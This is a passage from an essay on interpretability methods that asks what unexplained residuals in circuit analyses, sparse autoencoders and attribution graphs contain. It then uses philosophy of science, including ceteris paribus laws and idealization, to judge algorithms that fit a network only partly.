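A residual that looks small on average may be concentrated on a few inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the sentences on which the indirect-object circuit does worst. They replaced everything outside the circuit with values from another sentence and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the network's. When the other sentence had the same place and object, as in earlier tests, the mean divergence over a million pairs was 0.59, but the highest was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations higher.

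In one of the worst sentences, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and then Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The network's top answer was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob". In all ten of the worst cases listed, the circuit repeated the giver's name. In eight of the ten, the object was a kiss, a necklace or a ring, three of only eight objects used across all the sentences.

Ten extreme cases are a small sample, but a second test, which paired sentences at random, showed a similar pattern. The worst results for kisses and necklaces tended to be especially bad, though the worst results for some other objects were poor too. The proposed algorithm uses only the names, so the object shouldn't matter. A plausible explanation is that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but the study did not identify any such components.

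The random pairing raised the mean KL divergence from 0.59 to 5.15. In most of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was now "them". This suggests that the rest of the network carries information about the sentence that the algorithm does not use, though this information may have little to do with choosing between the two names.

The residual of a circuit for another task was much easier to explain. GPT-2 small has to continue "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. With random pairing, the worst cases combined years late in a century with replacement sentences about years such as 1601. Few endings are possible after 94 and nearly all are possible after 01, so mixing the two should distort the output most in these cases, and no hidden mechanism is needed to explain them. The circuit gave the same top answer as the network in all ten of the worst cases.

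### The error of sparse autoencoders

Researchers also find residuals inside activations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few active features, and its error is the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Anyone with the autoencoder can compute this error exactly from the activation, because the autoencoder is a fixed function. Testing whether a very simple formula can predict the error is more informative.

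Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear formula to 150,000 activations from language models and tested it on about 97,000 others. Depending on the autoencoder, it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. The squared size of the error was even more predictable, at 70% to 95%. Larger autoencoders also mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. This lets us split an activation x into three parts:

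$$x = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + Bx + n(x)$$

The autoencoder captures the first part, and the matrix B predicts the second. Engels and colleagues call the third, n(x), nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, larger autoencoders with the same number of active features left less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. They interpret this to mean that linear error includes features that a larger autoencoder would learn, while nonlinear error contains fewer of them.

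Engels and colleagues checked this by training a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoders left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the features found in the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are modest. When they put either part back into the network, the network's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error is not just noise that the rest of the network ignores.

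### Error nodes

Attribution graphs, a method from the AI company Anthropic, show this kind of error explicitly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a network's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates their outputs with sparse features. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

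To study a particular prompt, researchers add the replacement model's errors back in at each point, so that it reproduces the original activations exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. Because the corrections guarantee a perfect match on that prompt, the match is no evidence for the explanation. A better measure is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. In one example, that share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a simpler version that has a separate transcoder for each layer.

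In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Sometimes the error nodes contain the mechanism researchers are looking for. In one example, Haiku refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind.

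A missing feature can also be ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the rhyming poems by Haiku that they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

A graph with few error nodes can still be a poor explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered three years labeled A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had selected 1945. That choice depended on attention patterns, which the method copies from the original model without explaining, so the missing mechanism was in neither the features nor the error nodes.

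### Arithmetic without a procedure

A residual might not contain another algorithm, and arithmetic in language models shows why. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit with 96% faithfulness, then examined single neurons in the MLP layers that produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers.

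Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one simple rule. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features of the input, such as whether the first number is even.

Several rules together produce the answer. Suppose one rule raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 130 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three boosts. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all neurons of one rule type, accuracy on the prompts that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, as we would expect if each type contributes only part of the answer.

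They also compared 50 prompts that the network got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the mistakes. But the neurons' combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker. This is weak evidence, because the sample and the difference are both small, but it suggests that the mistakes come from the same rules as the correct answers. If someone proposed ordinary column subtraction as the network's algorithm, it would match most of the answers, and the mismatches would not reveal a second procedure.

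Even this conclusion is provisional, because a collection of rules may have a shorter description in terms of other variables. Ameisen and colleagues also found many heuristics when Haiku added 36 and 59, but could group them into two pathways, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. They also discuss Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that a language model represents numbers partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only a few such components and the number's overall size preserved much of the model's accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only for rules that people would recognize.

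### Four questions about a residual

These cases suggest four questions that researchers can ask before they decide what a residual contains:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a simple rule predict the residual on new data? | It has structure, though this may come from the task or the tool | It may be noise, or too complex for the rule |
| Does restoring a few components remove most of it? | Those components probably do something the explanation omits | Many small effects become more likely |
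| Does it recur across wordings and methods? | It is unlikely to be an accident of one test | It may be chance or approximation error |
| Does removing it change the network's behavior? | It probably matters to the network | It may be irrelevant, or something else may take over |

A tool can produce a predictable residual by itself. If an autoencoder's output were always 10% too small, its error would be exactly 0.1 times the activation, which a linear formula predicts perfectly. The Gemma autoencoders that Engels and colleagues studied do shrink activations by about 10%, so the researchers checked whether the predicted error pointed in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was only about 0.5, so shrinkage explains at most part of the result.

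Engels and colleagues also tried to find the source of the error. The features of earlier components predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error in one layer, so the source of most of it remains unknown. The autoencoder's own output predicted 50%, but this is partly circular, because the definition of the nonlinear error includes that output. For the sentences about kisses and necklaces, the natural next step would be to restore the heads outside the circuit a few at a time and see whether "Jacob" changes back to "Stephen". Restoring the same number of random heads would provide a baseline.

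Recurring failures can be misleading if the same flaw in a test causes them all. A third circuit that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function. In seven of its ten worst cases with random pairing, the replacement values came from the same piece of code, which had a parameter called "file". The failures depended more on that replacement than on the functions being described.

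Experiments that remove the unexplained remainder also need a baseline. Engels and colleagues describe a finding by Gurnee that replacing activations with an autoencoder's output harms a network's predictions more than random changes of the same size. This seemed to show that the autoencoder's error contained something especially important, but the difference disappeared when later studies compared the replacement with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. Networks seem to be more sensitive to changes in such directions than to random ones, whether or not the change removes a particular mechanism.

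### Small averages and rare mechanisms

Suppose a separate mechanism takes over on one prompt in 10,000, and an otherwise perfect explanation fails on all of those prompts. The explanation is still 99.99% accurate. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of the failures, and a sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Researchers can instead estimate how large the errors in the tail are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, an error level that at least 99% of cases stay below. But this places no limit on the error in the remaining 1%, which could include every case involving the rare mechanism, even if such cases were a hundred times more common.

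Searching for the worst cases finds failures more efficiently than sampling at random, as the necklace sentences show, but only among the inputs that researchers include. The indirect-object sentences had eight possible objects, so even a million pairs could not have revealed a failure that occurs only with a ninth object.

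## Partial fit as a law with exceptions

Ceteris paribus laws are generalizations that hold "other things being equal" and so tolerate exceptions. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, introduce them with the example that higher demand for a product usually raises its price, but perhaps not after a natural disaster or when sellers don't know about the demand. "The network adds X and Y first" might be a law of this kind. If so, a failed swap would not refute it, just as one price that fails to rise with demand does not refute the law of demand.

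In a simplified version of the adding network, X, Y and Z are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose that when we copy the partial sum X + Y from one input into another, the network gives the predicted total only if the copied sum is 13 or less. Of the 100 possible pairs of X and Y, 72 have a sum of 13 or less, so 72% of swaps succeed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) says that "ceteris paribus" can mean either that all other factors stay the same or that disturbing factors are absent. Every swap meets the first condition automatically, because anything that doesn't depend on the swapped part keeps its value from the base run. So a failed swap can't be excused by a change in some other factor, only by interference, which is much harder to specify.

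### Why Fodor expected exceptions

Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that higher-level laws have exceptions because the lower level can realize a higher-level state in many ways. One of his examples is Gresham's law, an economic generalization about monetary exchange. People may hand over wampum or dollar bills, or sign a check, and physics has no single category for all of these. Each kind of exchange follows physical laws, which usually lead to the result economists predict. An exception occurs when one physical form of exchange leads to a different result without any physical law failing.

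Economists could remove the exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate economic category, but they would then have no generalizations about money. Fodor concluded that we accept exceptions to keep useful categories, and expect a lower-level science to explain the exceptions. Exceptions to the most basic laws "had better be random", he wrote, because there is no lower level to explain them.

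Neural networks fit this picture well. A partial sum of 13 can come from eight different pairs of X and Y, each with its own activations. Recording the results separately for all 100 pairs would eliminate the exceptions, but it would give us a lookup table instead of an algorithm for addition. The weights and activations also determine every output, so a lower-level explanation exists for each failed swap.

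However, the weights and activations would explain the failures of a completely wrong algorithm just as well. Fodor started from generalizations that he already had reason to accept. His argument shows that laws can have exceptions, but not how to tell a law with exceptions from a false generalization.

### The charge of emptiness

Earman and Roberts discuss a dilemma from the philosopher Marc Lange. The law of demand is false without a hedge, but adding "unless something interferes" seems to reduce it to the claim that the price will rise unless it doesn't, since nobody can list everything that might interfere. Lange thinks scientists share an unspoken understanding of what counts as interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he contrasts this with someone who claims to run a four-minute mile and adds an exception after each failure, such as "not on this track" or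 "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". A researcher who changes which cases an algorithm is supposed to cover after every failed swap is doing the same thing as the runner.

Stephen Schiffer raised a related problem for psychology. People who want something usually take steps to get it, but many physical conditions could stop them, and psychologists have no terms for most of these. One could try to complete the law by adding a condition from neuroscience that, together with the person's brain state, guarantees the action. Schiffer replied that some brain states probably have no such condition. Fodor then allowed a brain state to be an exception to one law about wanting if it satisfied enough other laws about wanting. But then it would be a law that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal, because the brain states behind thirst satisfy plenty of other laws about thirst.

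Earman and Roberts conclude that a ceteris paribus law is a work in progress. If scientists know the missing condition, they should state it and drop the hedge. A heated metal bar may not expand if someone is hammering on its ends, so the law should specify that no outside stress acts on the bar. Similarly, we can say that the simplified network adds X and Y first for partial sums of up to 13. Anyone can make the broader claim fail by copying in a 14, and for Earman and Roberts, a generalization that people can systematically break in this way isn't true even "other things being equal".

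### Explaining each exception

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey try to save hedged laws without completing them. They compare the hedge to a check, because anyone who asserts the law promises to explain each exception by a factor that is independent of the law and that also explains something other than the exception.

Suppose a researcher claims that swaps fail for partial sums above 13 because the simplified network stores those sums twice and relies on the second copy when a swap replaces the first. If the failed swaps are the only evidence for a second copy, this is just an excuse. Runs without swaps could provide independent evidence. If the claim is right, the neurons that supposedly hold the second copy should become active only when X + Y is above 13, and disabling them should make the network less certain of its answers to those inputs. Swapping both copies together should also make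 the failures disappear.

Researchers can sometimes detect a likely cause of a failure before it happens. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examines language models that solve synthetic grade-school math problems one quantity at a time. Probes of their internal states indicate whether a model represents a quantity as necessary and ready to compute. Most mistakes involved quantities that a model wrongly represented as necessary and ready, and the probes predicted some mistakes before the model wrote its first step. A probe only shows what information is present, so establishing the cause would also require changing these states and checking whether the mistakes disappear.

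A generalization isn't a law just because its exceptions have independent explanations. Earman and Roberts point out that "all spherical bodies conduct electricity" meets Pietroski and Rey's conditions, even though a body's shape has nothing to do with whether it conducts. If a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and the same structure explains other facts about it, such as how it responds to heat.

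Dead neurons cause the same problem. If we align X + Y with neurons that do nothing, every failed swap has a good independent explanation, because other neurons hold the real partial sum and also explain the network's ordinary answers. Pietroski and Rey's conditions would therefore allow the law that, other things being equal, the dead neurons carry X + Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz proved that the conditions require little more than an independently identifiable, deterministic cause for every outcome. A network whose weights and activations fix its output meets that requirement almost automatically. Pietroski and Rey's test helps us spot excuses, but we need other evidence that the algorithm's variable makes a difference.

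### Mechanisms that work but lose

Nancy Cartwright answers that laws describe capacities. A magnet has the capacity to attract steel, and it keeps that capacity when something holds a paper clip in place. John Stuart Mill had earlier argued, similarly, that balloons aren't an exception to the law of falling bodies, because the real law is that heavy bodies tend to fall, and the air counteracts this tendency. On this view, the simplified network might tend to use the copied partial sum in every swap, even when something else outweighs that tendency.

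Earman and Roberts object that if a capacity implies nothing definite about behavior, any behavior is compatible with it. They also doubt that a tendency explains what happened if other factors may have been stronger. A common reply is that we can work out the joint effect of several tendencies if we know how they add up, as we do with physical forces. This reply suits language models well, because their components add their outputs to a running total from which the model computes a score for each possible answer. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a component contributes to an answer the model does not give.

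Suppose we copy in a partial sum of 14. The swapped neurons add 2 to the score of the predicted total, and the second copy adds 3 to the score of the old total, so the old total wins by 1. In another network, the swapped neurons add nothing when the sum is above 13, so the old total wins by 3. Both networks give the same wrong answer and have the same IIA. If we disable the second copy, the predicted total wins by 2 in the first network but still gets no support in the second, which shows that only the first network has a mechanism that works but was outweighed.

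Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found something similar in language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, which often make mistakes with balanced parentheses. Some components reliably promote the correct answer over a wide range of inputs, while others promote wrong ones, and the models make errors when the unreliable components dominate. Strengthening the reliable components raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability. For a model that started at 0%, an explanation that mentioned only the reliable components would have predicted none of its original answers, but would still have described something the model was doing. Strengthening almost any component enough might force the right answer, so evidence like this needs a control showing that the same boost to randomly chosen components works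 much less well.

For Cartwright, a capacity also has to stay the same from one situation to the next. The positional mechanism for retrieving items from a list doesn't quite do this, because it becomes less precise toward the middle of the list. A law about the mechanism would have to include this loss of precision.

### Stating the range

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that explanations need invariant generalizations, not laws. A generalization is invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the conditions it mentions. "All the coins in this pocket are dimes" stays true if the weather changes, but a penny put in the pocket doesn't become a dime, so the generalization can't explain why any coin there is a dime. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), Woodward adds that invariance comes in degrees and is compatible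 with exceptions.

For the simplified network, an invariance claim could read, "In prompts with this wording and with numbers from 1 to 10, replacing the partial sum in layer 7 with any value from 2 to 13 makes the network output that value plus Z." This claim has no open-ended hedge, and a single failed swap in the stated range would refute it. If a few swaps in the range fail, the researcher can add a success rate. The claim also describes what the network would do if the partial sum were different, which is what Woodward wants from an explanation. It does not cover larger sums or different wording.

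Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock require, at a minimum, that the generalization hold for at least two values of the variable when an intervention sets them. The group of English-speaking cities in the language task fails this test, because every swap within it replaces English with English. But the minimum is easy to meet, since one successful swap between two inputs with different partial sums would be enough. Lange thinks it is too weak to separate laws from accidents, so the size of the range matters.

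Invariance is also different from wide coverage, since an algorithm can match a network's ordinary answers to all 1,000 addition problems and still fail most swaps.

An intervention in Woodward's sense must affect the outcome only through the variable in question. Researchers can therefore set aside the result of a swap that works through a hidden pathway, but they need evidence that the pathway exists. If they reject a swap only because it failed, their claim that the model fits is empty, because no failed swap could count against it.

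### Failures with no known condition

Now suppose that at every partial sum from 2 to 20, 28% of swaps fail, and nobody can find a condition that predicts which ones. The overall score is 72%, as before, but we can no longer state a range in which the algorithm always works.

In *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, Fenton-Glynn (2016) discusses exceptions to laws that can occur without an interfering factor. An ice cube in hot water almost always melts, but for a tiny share of the possible arrangements of molecules it would grow, even if the glass were completely isolated. Fenton-Glynn calls a law with such exceptions "minutis rectis", meaning that it holds when the details are right. The scattered failures in the network could be similar. The activations for a partial sum of 9 vary from one source to another, and some may not work after a swap.

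These exceptions are a problem for invariance. We can't say that the network would give the predicted total if we set the partial sum to 9, because we might copy in one of the versions that fail. Fenton-Glynn considers ruling out interventions that produce the wrong details, but doubts that anyone could do this without just excluding the unwanted results. He prefers to replace the law with a probabilistic one. This requires a probability distribution over the detailed states, which determines how likely each outcome is. The failures are then no longer exceptions, because the new law gives them a probability.

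For the network, the new law would be that copying in any partial sum gives the predicted total with a probability of 0.72. This figure depends on how we choose the inputs, so the law has to specify how they are chosen. The law also requires the failures to be evenly scattered. In thermodynamics, the bad arrangements are a similarly tiny share of the possibilities in every visible state. For the network, we can test whether the success rate stays near 72% for each partial sum, for each value of Z and for new inputs. The network that always fails above 13 would not pass this test, although its overall success rate is the same.

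The accounts disagree about whether a generalization with scattered failures can be a law. On Pietroski and Rey's account, it doesn't count as one until someone finds independent explanations for the failures. On Cartwright's, it counts if the swapped neurons support the predicted total about as strongly in the failed swaps as in the successful ones. That requires measuring the support, but not knowing the condition under which swaps fail. Woodward's account rules out the exact generalization but can accept the probabilistic one if setting a different partial sum changes which total is likely.

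Earman and Roberts accept what they call near-laws, which are at least approximately true in almost all of their intended applications. Thermodynamics easily meets this standard, and an algorithm that fails on one swap in a million might too, but a 28% failure rate is far too high. They would still accept a precise statistical claim about the network, and they think such claims can explain things without being laws. That seems right for the scattered case. The 72% figure can show that the partial sum influences the answer if the predicted total is much rarer without the swap, but it doesn't justify saying that the network adds X and Y first on any particular input.

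### Searching for the other things

Researchers can repeat the same swap in a neural network as often as they like, altering one component each time. Economists can't rerun a market with the same buyers and sellers and change only one thing, so they have to compare similar markets or assign a change at random so that unknown factors balance out on average. To find out why a swap failed, researchers can copy activations into it from a similar successful swap until the failure disappears. The last component they copied is then a candidate for the interfering factor, and they can test it on other failed swaps.

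Fodor and Schiffer were also writing about sciences that rely on other sciences to explain their exceptions. A psychologist who can't explain a lapse may reasonably expect the answer to come from neuroscience. Interpretability researchers work at both levels, so they have less excuse for leaving "other things being equal" unexplained.

Evolution gives biologists a reason to trust their hedged laws, but interpretability researchers mostly lack such a reason. Schurz argues that birds normally fly because species whose vital functions usually failed would not have survived. Training selects networks in a similar way, but usually for correct outputs rather than for following a particular algorithm.

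Even a direct search can't complete every law, because several components may interfere only in combination, and copying activations can itself create unnatural states. New inputs can also introduce factors that no earlier input did. Interpretability researchers can't list every prompt that might make an algorithm fail, just as biologists can't list everything that might stop a bird from flying.

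## Partial fit as idealization

People who treat an algorithm as a law with exceptions still believe the law. They could instead admit that the algorithm is false of the network and use it anyway, as scientists do with many of their best models. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik defines idealizations as assumptions that people make without regard for whether they are true, often knowing they are false.

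The ideal gas law helps to separate idealization from abstraction and approximation, because it involves all three. In the law, $PV = nRT$, pressure times volume equals the amount of gas times its temperature times a constant. The law is an abstraction because it leaves out which gas is in the container. Its predictions are close for most gases, though not at low temperatures or high pressures, so it is also an approximation. The idealization is the assumption behind the law that a gas consists of points that take up no space and exert no forces on each other, which is not true of any real gas. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), Norton says that an approximation describes the real system inexactly, while an idealization refers to a different system that resembles the real one in some respects.

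The three-step equality algorithm leaves out the small network's second hidden layer. This omission is an abstraction and causes no mismatch. Saying that about 70% of swaps in the simplified adding network give the predicted total is an approximation, since the figure is 72%. Someone who knows about the failures but still says that the network adds X and Y first on all inputs is idealizing, because they are describing a simpler network than the real one.

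Beckers and colleagues count idealization as one form of approximate abstraction. Their measure gives the size of the error, but not whether there is a good reason to accept it. Accepting a failed hypothesis's errors isn't enough to make it an idealization. *SIDEs* (2024) makes this point about methods for explaining AI systems, arguing that judging an idealization requires considering how people handle its limits and where they use it, as well as how accurate it is.

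### Idealizations to remove later

Ernan McMullin saw idealization as temporary, with scientists simplifying a problem to make progress and then adding back what they left out. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, describe a thesis based on this view, that a model explains only if removing its idealizations would make it more accurate. The positional algorithm for retrieving items from a list meets this condition. It predicted the network's output probabilities poorly by itself, but very well once researchers added the blur and the two other mechanisms.

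Other algorithms fail the test because they have the wrong variables, so researchers have to replace the variables rather than add detail. Any detail that researchers add back also has to explain something, and the error nodes in an attribution graph don't.

McMullin's account also suggests an experiment. Bakshi's seminar notes on idealization quote him as saying that the support for Galileo's law of falling bodies was at first "asymptotic". As experimenters came closer to the ideal conditions, they saw the behavior come closer to the law. We can do the same in the adding network by gradually weakening the second copy of the partial sum. If that copy outweighs the swapped neurons by 3 to 2, as in the earlier example, the network outputs the predicted total once the copy is below two-thirds of its normal strength. If the swapped neurons add nothing above 13, weakening the copy will never make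 the network output the predicted total, and the algorithm isn't a simplified description of what happens there.

Removing every idealization from a model may be too much to ask. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the standard account of removing idealizations has itself become too idealized, and that scientists have other ways to justify inferences from a model.

Michael Weisberg calls McMullin's kind of idealization "Galilean" and distinguishes it from two others. Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that matter most, with no plan to restore the rest. Multiple-models idealization keeps several models that may contradict one another, because no single model serves every purpose. An algorithm that fits 72% of swaps could be any of the three, depending on why researchers use it. It is Galilean if they plan to repair it, minimalist if they think that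 what it omits is unimportant, and part of a multiple-models idealization if they want it for a purpose that a more accurate algorithm would serve less well.

### Distorting only what makes no difference

In *Depth* (2008), Strevens gives a strict version of the minimalist view, on which an idealized model may distort only factors that make no difference to what it explains. The distortions then show which factors those are. Modelers who give molecules no size, for example, signal that collisions between them play no part in explaining why a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks.

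Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, explains that Strevens reads "zero" in such assumptions as "close enough to zero". How close it must be depends on the question. An economist explaining why four neighboring gas stations charge the same price can assume that customers learn the prices at no cost. There is much less room for error if the question is why the stations put up such big price signs.

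We can apply this reading to the AND network that got 81.25% of swaps right. The alignment treats each neuron as carrying only one input, though each also gets a small extra from the other. If we call the sum of these two extras e, the network's total when both inputs are true is

$$h_1 + h_2 = 0.95 + e$$

The network answers "true" only if the total is above 1, which requires e to be above 0.05. Its actual value of 0.10 is high enough, but zero isn't. The extras make a difference even to an ordinary answer, so on Strevens's account, the algorithm can't leave them out. With the lower threshold of 0.94, which fixes every failed swap, the network answers correctly whether e is 0.10 or zero. The assumption that each neuron carries only one input is just as false as before, but it no longer makes a difference to the answer.

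A failed swap usually shows that something the algorithm leaves out makes a difference to the output. The main exception is a swap that puts the network in a state that no input produces. If the omitted detail matters only in such states, then on Strevens's account, an explanation of the network's ordinary answers can leave it out.

According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, idealizations are usually defended by showing, typically one at a time, that each distorts only irrelevant features. Testing one at a time is risky in networks with backup components, such as GPT-2 small with its name mover heads and their backups, because each group of heads can seem irrelevant when tested alone.

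### Distorting causes that matter

Potochnik, unlike Strevens, thinks an idealization may distort even causes that make a difference. On her view, people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a causal pattern that it fits and that is relevant to what they want to know. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another. It may hold only over a limited range and have exceptions within that range.

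One of her examples is the assumption that a population is infinitely large, which lets biologists ignore genetic drift (random changes in how common a gene is). Even if drift affected the trait they are studying, they can still use the assumption to explain the role of natural selection, though not the role of drift, as long as drift didn't overwhelm the effect of selection.

By this standard, the simple algorithm can be a good explanation of the AND network for someone who wants to know how its answer depends on p and q, but not for someone who wants to know what the first neuron carries, because the extras are part of what that person is asking about. In the adding network, the second copy outweighs the swapped neurons when the partial sum is above 13, so the algorithm can't explain those outputs on Potochnik's account either. But she could accept "the network adds X and Y first" as an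 explanation for someone who wants to know how the partial sum usually affects the answer, while Strevens would object that the second copy changes 28% of the results.

Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that greater accuracy can make an explanation worse. Game theory can explain cooperation among bacteria and governments, partly because it assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Adding the genetics of one species would make the explanation more accurate for that species but hide what it shares with the other cases. Similarly, many networks could run the equality algorithm with a few exceptions each, but an explanation that lists one network's exceptions applies only to that network.

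Catherine Elgin calls useful false assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". As Potochnik describes Elgin's view, a claim need only be true enough for its role. A researcher could assume that the first neuron carries only p when explaining the AND network's answers, but couldn't report this as a discovery about the neuron. Potochnik adds that the purpose of the whole explanation matters. She also rejects Elgin's requirement that everything we accept form a coherent whole, because idealizations for different purposes often contradict each other.

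Some philosophers grant that idealizations are useful but deny that they are part of the explanation. Kareem Khalifa, for example, thinks they help people reach an explanation that is approximately true. Potochnik replies that this makes it hard to see why scientists keep idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available. She still thinks that the model as a whole should be approximately true and that the system has to fit the pattern, which rules out an alignment to dead neurons.

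She requires that a departure from the truth be "insignificant" for the purpose, but this criterion sets no limit on how many swaps may fail. Researchers could therefore excuse almost any failure by choosing their purpose afterwards. They can avoid much of this problem by stating the purpose before they run the swaps.

### Asking a narrower question

Strevens ties relevance to what we want to explain, so his account might accept more algorithms if we ask a narrower question. For example, we could ask only why the AND network answers "false" when at least one input is false. The highest total in these cases is 0.55, or 0.50 without the extras, both far below the threshold of 1. The extras make no difference to these answers, so the algorithm may ignore them.

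But the algorithm also fits perfectly here, since it correctly predicts the network's output for all 24 swaps after which the algorithm outputs "false". The same is true of the adding network if we consider only partial sums up to 13. Narrowing the question excludes the failures and leaves an accurate account of part of the network's behavior. Jones similarly argues in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that the Lotka–Volterra equation, a model of predators and prey, is exactly true of populations that meet its conditions. Real populations may never meet such conditions, whereas the adding network does receive numbers with small partial sums.

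We could also ask a vaguer question: why do most swaps on the AND network come out as the algorithm predicts? The extras make no difference to this, because 24 of the 32 swaps would still come out right without them. But 24 would also come out right if the neurons were dead. On Strevens's account, removing unneeded information improves an explanation, so we would also have to remove the claim that these neurons carry p and q, and then the algorithm isn't needed to answer the question.

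Narrowing the question can therefore make an algorithm a good idealization in Strevens's sense, but the algorithm should then fit perfectly on whatever it explains, apart from failures in unnatural states. If it doesn't, the question is still too broad or the algorithm leaves out something that matters.

### One wrong pair

Geiger and colleagues discuss a harder case, the network that follows the equality algorithm except on one pair of unequal objects. With ten shapes, the second pair can be any of 100 combinations. If the network treats one of them, a circle followed by an oval, as equal, it gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs, and 1% of swaps fail for each intermediate variable. The original circuit, M, can be modified so that its second variable also takes the value "same" for a circle followed by an oval. The modified circuit, M*, fits the network perfectly.

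The network's answer to this input is wrong whichever circuit we prefer, because the task determines the right answer. But whether the network also misrepresents the input depends on the circuit. Under M, the variable should be "different" but the network is in its "same" state, so it misrepresents the two shapes as equal. Under M*, that state means "equal, or a circle followed by an oval", which is true of the input. If we always preferred the circuit with the best fit, we could describe any mistake as a correct representation of some odd property.

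This matters because, on many philosophical accounts, a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Under M*, an intervention can still produce an error. If we copy the "same" state into a run with a circle and a square, the state is wrong under both circuits. But we caused that error, and under M* we still can't say that the network made one by itself.

Geiger and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons to prefer M. One is error correction. If the larger system around the network tends to correct the wrong answer, M may be the ideal that those corrections move the network toward. Researchers can test this by training the network further and checking whether the circle and oval start to produce the "different" state.

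However, a network has this tendency only while someone is training or correcting it. Even then, correction pushes the network toward right answers, which it can reach without following M. For example, a later layer could learn to reverse the answer for the circle and oval while the earlier state stayed the same. Every ordinary answer would then be right, but swaps could still reveal the exception. And if the training data labeled circles and ovals as equal, correction would push the network toward M*.

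The other reason is simplicity. M has no exception, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that a general practice of attributing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. It doesn't in this example, because M and M* make the same prediction for every pair, including pairs of new shapes, except the circle and oval, which only M* gets right. Simplicity would help if the exception were likely to disappear with more training, or if researchers had found it in a small, noisy sample. M also has the shorter description, but whether that outweighs its error depends on how one measures compression.

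M and M* both predict that copying in a "different" state from another run should correct the wrong answer. Only M supports calling this swap a repair, because on M the comparison of the second pair went wrong while the rest of the circuit worked normally. That may make M seem better at locating the fault, but the preference for M has to come from something besides the network's current causal structure, such as the task, the training or what people want to know. This suits Potochnik's account. Strevens's account could use M to explain the other answers, but not the wrong one, because the exception makes it wrong.

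### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations to capture what is in the network. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behavior, which they call the ur-explanation. It consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough.

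They also require explanations to be "ontic", meaning that everything an explanation mentions must be real. They contrast these with explanations that may use idealizations to make something predictable or understandable. In one of their examples, a pen is said to have fallen off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This gives a series of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether.

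By this standard, M* is better than M, because M wrongly puts the network in a "different" state when the input is the circle and oval. Their definition allows for degrees of faithfulness, so M can still be largely faithful, but its one false claim counts only against it. They also accept that an ur-explanation may be a collection of faulty heuristics. If that is how a language model does arithmetic, column addition is the wrong explanation, even if it matches most of the answers.

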